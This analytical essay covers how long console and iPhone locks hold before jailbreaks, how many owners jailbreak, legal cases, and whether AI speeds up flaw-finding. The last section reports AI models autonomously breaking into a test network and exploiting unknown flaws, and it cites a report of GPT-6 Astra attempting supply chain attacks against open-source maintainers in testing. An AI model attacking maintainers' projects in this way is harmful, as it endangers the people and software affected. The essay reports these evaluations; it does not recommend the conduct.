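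Siguza thinks the biggest loss was shared knowledge. Before iOS 14, public research was almost as advanced as private research. Afterwards, the techniques for using a flaw became more valuable than the flaw itself, and people stopped publishing them. In May 2025 there was no public kernel exploit for iOS 17 or 18, although Apple kept reporting flaws that attackers had already used. High prices and secrecy help explain why public research fell behind. But prices are high partly because defences are strong and buyers pay more for exploits that are hard to find, so it is difficult to separate the effect of prices from the effect of defences.

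Demand for jailbreaks has fallen. In 2013, people downloaded evasi0n more than seven million times in four days. When Dopamine 3.0 came out, a reader asked in the top-rated comment on MacRumors whether people were still jailbreaking. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon, jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* is by a writer who built a career on jailbreaking. He remembers finding new add-ons every day in the early years, and thinks the community had changed by about iOS 9.

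Apple gave owners many of the features they had jailbroken their phones to get. It added a panel of quick settings in 2013, other companies' keyboards in 2014, a dark mode in 2019, home-screen widgets in 2020 and free placement of icons in 2024. Hobbyists had offered versions of all of these years earlier. Since 2015 Apple has also let owners install apps they build themselves without a paid developer account. EU rules have obliged Apple to allow outside app stores in the European Union since March 2024, and Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the iPhone is partly open there.

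However, the timing doesn't support falling demand as the main cause. Waits for a jailbreak had already passed a year when outside app stores arrived, more than two years after the release of iOS 15. The first wave of copied features came in 2013 and 2014, just before two of the shortest waits of the decade. Fear of prosecution doesn't fit the timing either, because the United States has exempted phone jailbreaking from its ban on breaking digital locks since 2010.

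Weak demand probably made the slowdown worse once it had begun. When a jailbreak takes two years to arrive and covers only old phones, few people write add-ons for it, so owners have less reason to refuse updates while they wait for the next jailbreak.

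## What do the cases show when put together?

Hackers now take longer to get full control of a new console than they did in the 2000s. Too few consoles have been released to say how much longer, and the possible causes are hard to separate.

### Steil's table

The table below is the full December 2010 version of Steil's table of broken devices, ordered from the quickest break to the slowest. He presented it as a guest speaker in the talk by bushing and colleagues. The aims are Steil's judgement of what the hackers wanted. The side effects are what else their work made possible.

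| Device and year | Time to break | Aim | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad, 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |
| iPhone, 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, removing the SIM lock | Piracy |
| Apple TV, 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | Piracy of Apple's media software |
| Wii, 2006 | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| PSP, Sony's handheld, 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| dbox2, a pay-TV receiver, 2000 | 3 months | Linux | Pay-TV decoding |
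| Xbox, 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| Nintendo DS, 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| GameCube, 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360, 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |

The median of the eleven dated entries is three months. Steil also listed the PlayStation 2 without a time and the iPod as under twelve months. Including the iPod would put the median between two and a half and three and a half months, depending on its exact time.

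The one-month figure for the Wii is doubtful. According to bushing and colleagues, drive chips let owners play pirated games almost from the start, but hackers needed about a year to break the console fully. Using the later date raises the median to four months.

In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil saw a clear link between how good a device's security was and how long it took to be hacked. The GameCube was an exception, lasting a year despite weak security. He thought hackers had neglected it while they worked on the more powerful Xbox. He also noted that devices had recently been hacked faster, probably because more people had become interested in hacking. Hackers nevertheless needed more than a year to publish full control of any major console released since 2013, although extending that trend would have predicted hacks within weeks.

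### The same count for newer consoles

In the next table, a console counts as broken when someone first publicly shows or publishes full control of it, even if only on one version of the hardware or software. If the console has a hypervisor, control of the kernel alone does not count. An official outlet is a way for owners to run their own software with the maker's permission.

| Console | Released | Full control first public | Time to break | Official outlet |
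|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 14 months | None |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Not yet | At least 18 months | None |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | 25 months | None |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2024 | 47 months | None |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | Not yet | At least 72 months | Developer mode |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 months | Developer mode from 2016 |

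The PlayStation 4 is dated from the congress where fail0verflow demonstrated Linux on it. The Switch is dated from when hackers published their exploits, though some had shown signs of control a little earlier. In 2019, Chen described a group that had scraped its way into the Xbox One's chip, but the table leaves that attack out because nobody published it. TechSpot called Gaasedelen's attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

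iPhones would need a table of their own. Apple releases several models a year that share most of their software, so they would outnumber the consoles while largely repeating one another. They would also change the picture. The jailbreak that Calif demonstrated on the iPhone Duo's first day on sale would probably count as a one-day break, as quick as the iPad's in 2010.

Two of the six consoles have no break date because nobody has publicly broken them yet. Statisticians call such cases censored. The Switch 2's time to break is unknown but must be more than 18 months. Leaving out the unbroken consoles would discard that information and bias the result towards weak locks. Counting them as broken today would also be wrong. Both methods happen to give a median of 36 months here.

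The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to include consoles that have not been broken. It counts each console for as long as it has been observed. At each age when a console was broken, we multiply the running estimate by the share of consoles still in the count that survived. An unbroken console leaves the count at its present age without lowering the estimate.

| Months after release | What happens | Consoles in the count | Calculation | Estimated share still unbroken |
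|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Switch breaks | 6 | 1 × 5/6 | 83% |
| 18 | Switch 2 drops out | 5 | – | 83% |
| 25 | PlayStation 4 breaks | 4 | 5/6 × 3/4 | 63% |
| 47 | PlayStation 5 breaks | 3 | 5/8 × 2/3 | 42% |
| 72 | Xbox Series drops out | 2 | – | 42% |
| 148 | Xbox One breaks | 1 | 5/12 × 0 | 0% |

The estimate first falls below half at 47 months, so the median time to break is almost four years. It ends at zero only because the Xbox One was the last console left in the count, so the zero does not show that every console breaks by its thirteenth year.

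### How little six consoles can show

An estimated 42% of the locks were still unbroken after 47 months, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 77%.

Small changes to the rules also change the median a lot. If control of the PlayStation 5's kernel counted as a break, its time would fall from 47 months to 23, and the median for all six consoles would fall to 25. Counting hardware revisions separately raises the median instead. The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) reports that Gaasedelen's attack does not work on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X. Adding those two as unbroken consoles raises the median from 47 months to 148. It only just stays at 148 if the redesigned Switch, which hackers opened with modchips in 2020, is added as well.

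The six console cases also overlap. Sony carried a flaw from the PlayStation 4 over to the PlayStation 5, and the hobbyist who jailbroke the Switch 2 did it through games for the first Switch.

Comparing the two tables would exaggerate the slowdown, because Steil's table also includes phones, a tablet and television boxes. The median for his seven consoles alone is six months, or twelve if the later date for the Wii is used. For consoles, then, the time to break the locks rose from somewhere between six and twelve months to about four years, though some of the older dates may not refer to full control.

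The evidence that consoles now take longer to break is stronger than the evidence for how much longer. Six of Steil's seven consoles were broken within about a year, and none of the six newer ones were. There are 1,716 ways to choose which six of the thirteen consoles are broken that quickly, and all six are older consoles in only seven of them. If a console's generation made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 245 tries. The Switch missed the one-year mark by less than two months, and counting it as a quick break raises the chance to about one in 40. That is still decent evidence of a slowdown, as long as one trusts Steil's dates and treats the consoles as independent.

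### Do locks fall because makers shut hobbyists out?

Steil summed up his theory of why locks get broken as "Linux is inevitable". If a maker does not let owners run Linux, he argued, hackers will sooner or later break the lock to run it themselves. In his table, people who wanted Linux or homebrew made almost every break, and piracy followed because the same lock had blocked it too. The PlayStation 3, which let owners install Linux, lasted longest. Steil thought it might have been the first console never to be broken if Sony had kept that option.

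Under this theory, the count for the PlayStation 3 should start in September 2009, when Sony stopped offering Linux on new models. That gives twelve months, the same as the Xbox 360, which he considered about equally secure. A checklist that bushing and colleagues showed in the same talk supports him on that point, since it lists nine security features for each console. The recount lowers the table's average from about eight months to five but leaves the median at three.

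Steil added that correlation is not causation. A more serious problem is that the recount depends on the disputed assumption that hardly anyone had seriously attacked the console before September 2009. Owners of older models also kept Linux until April 2010, so one could just as well start counting then and get about four months. Almost any lock looks weak if the count starts with the person who eventually broke it and ignores everyone who had failed. The same method would shrink the Xbox One's twelve years to two, counting from when Gaasedelen began.

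The order of events also fits the theory less neatly than the official description of the talk by bushing and colleagues suggests. The description dates the first PlayStation 3 hacks to soon after Sony removed Linux, but Hotz reached the hypervisor in January 2010, three months before Sony removed Linux from existing consoles, so that removal cannot have provoked him. Steil replied to a commenter that the Linux-free model had provoked Hotz, who was looking for holes it might share with the older one. That may be so, but slides from the University of Arizona identify the Linux option as Hotz's way in. The option may have kept some hackers content, but it also gave the first successful one a place to start. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have developed and sold the PSJailbreak dongle in the four months after April, which suggests that its makers had begun earlier.

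The angriest comments under Steil's post were about money. A commenter called John argued that nobody sells modchips for $150 to people who only want homebrew. He said some so-called Linux hacks contained code used only to get past checks in commercial games. He also claimed that he had written a hack for piracy himself, and had added anti-piracy features only to protect himself.

Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, replied that people with no interest in the business side usually made the first break, and that companies turned it into products afterwards. He argued that hacking depends so much on luck that few people would pay for it before knowing whether it would work. He accepted that the PlayStation 3 dongle was an exception. He agreed that hackers had rewritten the Xbox 360's disc-drive software for piracy, but said Steil had left that hack out because it didn't let anyone run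 their own code.

That is a fair reason, but the omission weakens Steil's claim about motives, because a table that excludes hacks useful only for copying games will contain few hacks made for copying games.

Rob Fahey takes a position between the two in GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity*. He calls the Linux explanation over-simplified because many people, often motivated by money, attacked the PlayStation 3 while it still ran Linux. But he thinks most of them built products from flaws that others discovered, and that the few people able to find such flaws left the console alone until Sony removed Linux. He asks whether the Linux option had kept the console free of piracy for four years.

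Fahey gives no figures for who was working on the console, but his account explains more of the evidence than either side's. Money can make a jailbreak spread even if it didn't motivate the person who found the flaw. In the recent cases, Gaasedelen wanted to preserve old games and Nguyen wanted Linux on the PlayStation 5, but within a day of Relapse's release, owners were using it to play new games for free.

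### The Xbox One does not settle it

Among the newer consoles, the locks on the Xbox One and Xbox Series have lasted the longest. These are also the two that let owners run their own software, which fits Steil's argument. But both are Microsoft designs that treat the owner as an attacker, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of allowing owners' software from the effect of the engineering.

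The PlayStation 4 is a somewhat useful comparison because Sony released it within days of the Xbox One. When fail0verflow showed Linux running on it in December 2015, Microsoft had not yet opened developer mode, so neither console had an official outlet. Engineering, rather than the outlet, can therefore explain why the PlayStation 4 was hacked first. According to *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan42, 2016), it had no hypervisor, and hackers could simply ignore its security processor. Developer mode may have protected the Xbox One over the following ten years, but there is no version of the console without it for comparison.

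Sony's consoles allow another rough comparison. By the definition used for the newer consoles, the PlayStation 3 lasted about 38 months, until Hotz reached its hypervisor. The PlayStation 4, which had no hypervisor, lasted 25 months, and the PlayStation 5, which had one, lasted 47. These figures are consistent with the hypervisor helping, but the PlayStation 3 could also run Linux for all 38 months, so its hypervisor may not be the only reason it outlasted the PlayStation 4.

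### Other reasons the times differ

It is easier to list a lock's features than to judge its quality. On the checklist from the 2010 talk, the original Xbox has four security features and the Wii has eight. The Xbox fell after four months, so the Wii did worse with twice as many features if it fell after one month, but much better if it fell after a year. A checklist also cannot show whether the maker built each feature properly. The PlayStation 3's encrypted hard drive counts as a feature, but bushing and colleagues explained how an owner could make the console decrypt any part of it.

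More people attack a popular console with exclusive games, which may be part of why the PlayStation 4 was broken so long before the Xbox One. But the maker of a popular console also has more to lose and may defend it harder, as Sony's run of updates around *Grand Theft Auto VI* suggests. We cannot tell which effect is larger just from how long each lock held.

The number of skilled people working on a lock matters separately from the prize for breaking it, because so few people have the skills. The GameCube's lock seems to have lasted months longer because the people who could break it found a rival console more interesting. On the iPhone, paid security work may have drawn such people away from public jailbreaks.

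Chance could account for much of the variation in how long the consoles lasted. The six newer consoles have spent 14 + 18 + 25 + 47 + 72 + 148 = 324 months unbroken, with four breaks, or one break for every 81 months. Suppose every console had the same chance of breaking in any given month, regardless of design, prize or hobbyists. The first of the six would then break after about 81 / 6 = 13.5 months on average, and a quarter of such consoles would last more than 112 months. In fact, the first broke after 14 months, and the longest-lasting went unbroken for 148.

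So luck alone could produce a spread about as wide as the real one. The technical details are better evidence that design mattered. One careless copy operation in Nvidia's code let people break into the Switch over a USB cable, while Gaasedelen's attack needed two precisely timed faults and about two years of work.

### Why software versions still seem to fall within weeks

The Switch 2 jailbreak fits the slowdown, though some headlines from late 2026 seem to contradict it. *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) describes a jailbreak that did not give full control and took longer to arrive than full control of the first Switch had.

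The PlayStation 5 is a more serious exception. Hackers demonstrated some kind of break on versions 14.10 and 14.20 within three weeks of each release. But Aurum (2026) reports in *PS5 Firmware 14.22 Is Out* that the method shown on 14.10 apparently could not copy a game's program files, which made it much less useful for piracy. According to the hackers themselves, the hypervisor on the latest software was still unbroken in early November. So these versions were broken within weeks only if a partial break counts.

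That doesn't make them strong. Sony replaced version 14.20 after twelve days, so we know only that it went twelve days as the current version without a public jailbreak. None of the versions Sony released that autumn stayed current for more than about three weeks, which is too short to show whether any of them would have held for three months. With updates this frequent, though, each version only has to hold until the next one is released.

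This approach works only if updates fix the flaws hackers are using. *PS5 Update 14.40 Adds Security Fixes as Jailbreak Status Stays Unclear* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Sony's notes for version 14.40 do not identify what it fixed. If the update left open the flaws behind Jordy's unreleased jailbreak, owners of fully updated consoles could get a public jailbreak in January.

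## How many owners get free once a lock is broken?

On every device with a published count, most owners kept the maker's lock even after hobbyists had broken it. The highest estimate of the share freed from the lock is about one device in eight, for iPhones and iPads around 2010. Most of the other estimates are a few percent or less.

### The Wii

In three years Nintendo released nine system updates for the Wii without stopping hobbyists from running their own software on it. In December 2010 bushing and colleagues put the number of Wiis at 73 million. About 30 million of them had a flawed bootloader, but only about 1 million people, equivalent to 1.4% of all consoles, used the Homebrew Channel, the main program for starting such software. Even if all of those people had consoles with the flawed bootloader, they would be only one in thirty of the people who owned one.

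Bushing and colleagues wrote the program, so they were in a good position to count its users, but they also had a reason to make it look popular. Their figure leaves out owners who only fitted a drive chip to play copied games. In *Nintendo Wii Security Model*, Bourdon (2011) estimated that owners had modified more than 2% of all Wiis, or about 1 million consoles. Those two numbers don't quite match, since 2% of 73 million Wiis is nearly 1.5 million, but either one is a small share.

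### The iPhone

Pinch Media and Flurry, which supplied app developers with usage statistics, made the early counts of jailbroken iPhones. 9to5Mac's *8.6% of iPhones are jailbroken, stats suggest* reports Pinch Media's count, and Cult of Mac's *Cydia Paid $8 Million To Jailbreak Devs Last Year* (2012) mentions Flurry's. Skycure, Zimperium and Jamf, which sell phone security to employers, made the later counts. SANS (2017) cites Skycure's, and the others appear in Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) and Jamf's *Security 360* (2026).

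| Date of count | Share jailbroken | Devices | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8.6% | iPhones | Pinch Media |
| 2010 | 6–12% | All devices running iOS | Flurry |
| 2016 | 0.56% | All devices running iOS | Skycure |
| Published March 2025 | 0.04% | Customers' devices running iOS | Zimperium |
| End of 2025 | 0.12% | Work devices running iOS or Android | Jamf |

Jamf's sample in the last row includes Android phones, which owners modify more often than iPhones, so the row does not show that iPhone jailbreaking tripled in 2025. Zimperium's figure for the two systems together is almost the same, at 0.1%.

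Early counts of jailbroken devices were rough. In August 2009, Middleton's *Jay Freeman, founder, Cydia* (2009) reported an estimate of just over 2 million from Freeman, whose program Cydia was the main app store for jailbroken phones. By October, Pinch Media had data on about 4 million jailbroken devices, according to AppAdvice's *How Bad Is Piracy In The App Store?* (2009). Freeman had more reason than Pinch Media to exaggerate, since he ran the store and was asking the US government to legalise jailbreaking, but his number was lower. Pinch Media may have included phones whose owners had since gone back to Apple's software.

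Many owners returned to locked phones between jailbreaks, because anyone who updated a phone or bought a new one was locked in again until hobbyists released a new jailbreak. Freeman said in 2012 that the share of devices that were jailbroken fell drastically in these gaps and climbed to around 12% when a new jailbreak came out. Evasi0n, a jailbreak for iOS 6, was installed seven million times in four days, which Freeman attributed to demand built up during the long wait for it. A popular jailbreak of 2011 had drawn only 1.4 million downloads in nine days, according to MacRumors (2013).

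The number of jailbroken devices probably peaked around then. iClarified's *Number of Devices Running Cydia in Past Two Months* (2013) reports Freeman's count of 22.8 million. Apple had sold roughly 500 million iOS devices by that time, so this was between 4% and 5% of all those sold, and a larger share of those still in use.

The recent figures are probably too low for phones in general. Employers' security software mostly runs on phones used for work, whose owners have good reason not to jailbreak them, and Zimperium says jailbreak tools try to hide from its software. But the security companies would profit from making jailbreaking look common, and they still found very little. If Zimperium missed nine out of ten jailbroken iPhones, the true share would be 0.4%, about a twentieth of Pinch Media's figure for 2009.

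### Consoles without a good count

In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online service. It told the press only that it had banned "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009). The best-known figure, from a report relayed by Kotaku, is as many as a million consoles, which is almost certainly wrong. Marc Whitten, who ran Xbox Live, denied it in VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*, but would not give the real number.

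A reader of Chalk's *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users* traced the figure of a million bans to a blog post about a friend who worked at a call centre. The friend had said that there were 600,000 bans so far, with instructions to reach a million by the end of the holidays. If the reader was right, the million was a target, reported second-hand.

MTLR's *Microsoft Bans 'Modded' XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009) reports the lowest estimate, "tens of thousands", from a law firm looking for banned owners who would sue Microsoft. The estimates run from well under 1% of members to 5%. VentureBeat's interviewer recalled that 1% or 2% of users had modified consoles in the early days, which is at least a plausible middle figure. All these figures leave out people who never went online with a modified console. They are also a poor measure of homebrew, because Microsoft was looking for consoles altered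 to play copied games.

Nobody seems to have published a count of modified Switches or PlayStation 5s. Sony had shipped more than 80 million PlayStation 5s by January 2026, according to GAMINGbible (2026), and that September's Relapse jailbreak worked on most of the consoles then in shops.

### A rough formula

Without a count, one can still estimate the share of owners who get free by multiplying three other shares:

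owners free = exposed × able and willing × not won back

"Exposed" is the share of all devices that a public jailbreak can open. "Able and willing" is the share of exposed owners who can use the jailbreak and want to. "Not won back" is the share of those owners whom the maker does not later bring back to its own software.

The Switch is a good example because the share of consoles exposed is fairly well known. When Temkin published the boot ROM flaw in April 2018, all 14.8 million consoles shipped were exposed. They made up about 12% of the total in May 2023, when sales had passed 125 million (Fortune, 2023), and about 10% a year later, when sales had reached 141 million (Black, 2024, *The Nintendo Switch Has A Ridiculously High Annual Player Rate*). Today they make up about 9.4%.

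For the second share one has to borrow from another device. In 2009, when jailbreaking an iPhone was easy and gave owners a lot, 8.6% of iPhones were jailbroken. For the third share, suppose Nintendo won nobody back. This is not far-fetched, since hackers got around one Switch update within four hours of its release, according to Nintendo Life (2019). Then:

0.094 × 0.086 × 1 = 0.008

That is 0.8% of all Switches, or about 1.3 million consoles. Using the Wii's rate of one in thirty instead of 8.6% gives 0.3%, or about half a million.

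The share of willing owners could be well above 8.6%, though. People who buy a console in its first year tend to be enthusiasts, and some buyers compared serial numbers to find a console with the flaw. If half of the owners whose consoles had the flaw had used it, the result would be 4.7%.

The calculation also leaves out modchips, which opened the corrected consoles. The IPR Center, a US government body that fights piracy, says the commercial group Team Xecuter took in tens of millions of dollars selling them. If each customer spent $50, every $10 million would mean 200,000 customers, spread over several kinds of console. Modchips might double the first estimate but would hardly increase it tenfold.

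### How makers win owners back

Makers regain control of some owners' consoles by requiring the latest software for new games, as Sony did with *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Some updates go further. Steil's *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew* describes a Microsoft update that overwrote the first bootloader in the console's rewritable storage.

A ban, by contrast, leaves the jailbreak in place but cuts off access to Xbox Live. Microsoft warned Xbox 360 owners in November 2008 that it would permanently ban modified consoles. The large wave of bans came a year later, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, which helped bring a record two million people onto Xbox Live at the same time. Kotaku notes that Microsoft banned consoles as well as accounts, so an owner could not get back online by opening a new account.

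Many banned owners tried to sell their consoles. Alexander (2009), in *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans*, found numerous recent advertisements for banned or modified consoles in New York alone. A seller who then bought an unmodified Xbox was back under Microsoft's lock, but somebody else now owned the modified console. The law firm complained that Microsoft had timed the bans to make more money from subscriptions. The EFF, a digital rights group, was more concerned that the terms of service let Microsoft send software to a console to look for modifications and cut off its owner, at the company's "complete and sole discretion".

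Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice*, warned that Sony can permanently ban both the account and the console. Because people now buy many games as downloads tied to an account, a banned owner could also lose access to games he had paid for.

A maker can ban only the consoles it detects. HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* suggested that Nintendo could check each Switch when it connected to its servers. But if ordinary software on the console does the check, an owner with full control can change that software to always report that the console is unmodified.

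Attestation makes this harder because a remote server can check a chip's signed statement of which software it is running. The server sends the device a random number so the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs that number together with a hash of the software it started, using a key that the software cannot read. If the signature is wrong or the hash is not on the approved list, the server refuses service. To get past attestation, the owner has to extract the key, take control after the chip has calculated the hash, or find a service that accepts weaker evidence.

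Phone owners already face similar checks. Many Android apps use Google's Play Integrity to detect phones whose owners have taken control of the system. Zimperium reports that a popular tool called Magisk can hide this from apps, so the check does not stop everyone. Employers also run their own checks, and Jamf says employers' access rules blocked the jailbroken phones it had detected from company data.

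Nintendo has reserved the right to impose the harshest penalty, which is disabling the console itself. *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* (Morris, May 2025) reported that Nintendo's new user agreement lets it make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner tampers with its protections. Nintendo did not explain how it would do this, and there seems to be no clear public case of it disabling an entire console. It may prefer bans because it can easily reverse a mistaken one, while disabling the wrong console would destroy a customer's property.

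### What US law allows

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works and selling tools that break them. The Librarian of Congress can make exceptions to the ban on breaking locks, but not to the ban on selling tools.

One exception covers phones. Freeman supported it in a filing that quotes the proposed wording, which covered jailbreaking for the "sole purpose" of running lawfully obtained programs. Apple objected, warning of "potentially catastrophic" attacks on phone networks and saying drug dealers might benefit from anonymous calls, according to 9to5Mac. The Librarian granted the exception anyway in 2010.

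The EFF then asked for the same treatment for consoles. The Entertainment Software Association (2012), which represents Microsoft, Nintendo, Sony and most large game publishers, opposed the request. It argued that an owner takes exactly the same steps to install Linux as to play a pirated game, so an exception for one would in practice protect the other. It said publishers put their games on consoles because they trust the locks, whereas the case for phones had not involved such clear copyright interests. It called the hobbyists a "relatively infinitesimal contingent" and said they could run Linux on thousands of other devices. The Librarian rejected the request later that year.

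The association also said that the vast majority of people who hack consoles do so mainly for piracy. This seems not to have been true of iPhones, since Pinch Media found pirated apps on only 38% of jailbroken devices. But a console game costs far more than most phone apps, so console owners have a stronger motive to pirate.

An American may therefore legally jailbreak an iPhone but not a PlayStation 5. Yet the share of iPhones that are jailbroken has fallen sharply since 2010, while the PlayStation 5 got its widest-reaching jailbreak in 2026. Owners appear to care more about what a jailbreak offers and how hard it is to get than about whether it is legal.

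The law matters more to the people who make and publish jailbreaks. Sony sued George Hotz, who had published the PlayStation 3's signing key, and the two settled in spring 2011. Hotz accepted a permanent court order against hacking Sony's products, which kept a very capable hacker away from its later consoles.

### Did the Team Xecuter case reduce supply?

The most important criminal case concerned a business called Team Xecuter. It had more than a dozen members, including developers, manufacturers and resellers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*. From 2013 to 2020 the group sold devices under a series of brand names, partly to evade enforcement. Some devices came with pirated games already installed, and customers had to buy a licence to unlock all the features of its Switch software.

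Prosecutors charged three men in 2020, but only Gary Bowser had been sentenced by early 2022. He ran the group's websites and dealt with its customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* records that he got 40 months in prison and agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million. A separate civil settlement brought the total he owed the company to $14.5 million, according to GeekWire.

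The prosecution wanted five years as a warning to others, while the defence asked for 19 months, according to TorrentFreak. Axios' *Nintendo wanted hacker's prison sentence to turn heads* (2022) reports that Nintendo also saw the sentencing as a chance to send a message. The judge agreed that deterrence was part of his job. According to Nintendo Life (2022), he said that one of the other defendants, Max Louarn, might get more than ten years. But Louarn and Yuanning Chen were both still at large.

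The harm the group did is hard to measure. The Justice Department put the losses at more than $65 million, and Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says it released new Switch hardware to combat hacking* cites a government figure of up to $150 million. These estimates depend on how many pirates would otherwise have bought the games, and both the prosecutors and the game companies had reason to favour a high number. Bowser's lawyers said he had earned about $320,000 in all.

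Nintendo's lawyer also blamed Team Xecuter for the cost of releasing a corrected Switch. That claim is doubtful, because Temkin and fail0verflow had published the boot ROM flaw for free. Nintendo would have had to correct its new consoles even if Team Xecuter had never sold anything.

The IPR Center claims that the investigation effectively shut down the world's largest producer of modchips, a group that Nintendo had tried to stop for years without much success. Investigators also seized eleven websites. Owners probably found it harder after that to get a finished product with instructions and someone to answer their questions. According to York University, another seller, Uberchips, settled with Nintendo for $2 million.

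But hobbyists later designed a cheap modchip for the Switch that anyone with the skill could build and small sellers could copy. Arresting a company's salesman doesn't remove a free design that thousands of people have already downloaded. The later jailbreaks for the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 also came from people who gave their work away. The case removed one large supplier, but without a count of modified Switches before and after the arrests, nobody can say whether fewer owners got free.

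## Is AI making locks fall faster?

AI has made software flaws much quicker and cheaper to find, and hackers have used it to work on at least three consoles. It is less clear that locks now fall sooner, because makers can use AI too. When a hacker used AI to find a hypervisor flaw in the PlayStation 5, Sony learned of the flaw and fixed it. But most of the breaks in the record predate these tools, so past times to break may be a poor guide to future ones.

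### A simulated company network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no weak path for models to find.

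OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April a model had only just completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

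Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The lack of a security team matters less for consoles, since nobody watches an owner at home either. But a mistake on one computer in a company network can give an attacker access to others, whereas a console is a single device whose maker controls nearly all the software on it. The test shows that a model can carry out a long attack unaided, but it doesn't show how long a console would withstand one.

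### Finding flaws and using them

The AI laboratories' own tests are closer to what a jailbreak developer does, because they target operating systems and browsers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

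OpenAI reported similar progress. Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found new, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. The last two rows of the table come from the company blogs of MindFort and noze (*GPT-6 Astra*). The other rows come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Model | Task | Result |
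|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 2 successes in several hundred attempts |
| Mythos Preview | The same | 181 successes, and partial control 29 more times |
| Mythos Preview | Attack about 1,000 open-source projects | Full control of 10 fully patched programs |
| Mythos Preview | Choose from 100 known Linux kernel flaws and exploit them | Chose 40, and more than half the attempts worked |
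| GPT-6 Astra | Exploit 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% |

The drop from 100% to 39% may mean the model had learned about the older flaws in training, or that the newer ones were harder. The 39% figure is probably more relevant to jailbreaking, because a jailbreak developer needs flaws the maker has not fixed.

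Strong defences still stopped the models in some cases. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did much better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, which is roughly the position of a console owner with a userland exploit. From there, it combined two to four flaws into a working kernel attack in nearly a dozen cases. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines apart, as the Xbox One's hypervisor does, but could not turn it into a working attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

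Most of these tests used software with public source code, which console hackers rarely have. Mythos Preview could also reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and Anthropic's researchers used this to find flaws that gave them full control of smartphones. But a model needs a readable copy of the program, and consoles encrypt their code. Leaks such as the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys are therefore more useful to hackers than they were before AI could help analyze the code.

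The price of searching software for flaws with AI is falling fast. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which the company had publicly available models look for one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. No model could find it in May 2026. One found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost was about $4. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if these results alarm customers. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack.

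### AI in recent jailbreaks

People still led the console attacks in which AI is known to have helped. Hajhamid used Codex against the Switch 2's browser, got stuck, and chose a different entry point himself. Gaasedelen had AI tools write emulators of the Xbox One's boot ROM, but he planned the attack and did the soldering.

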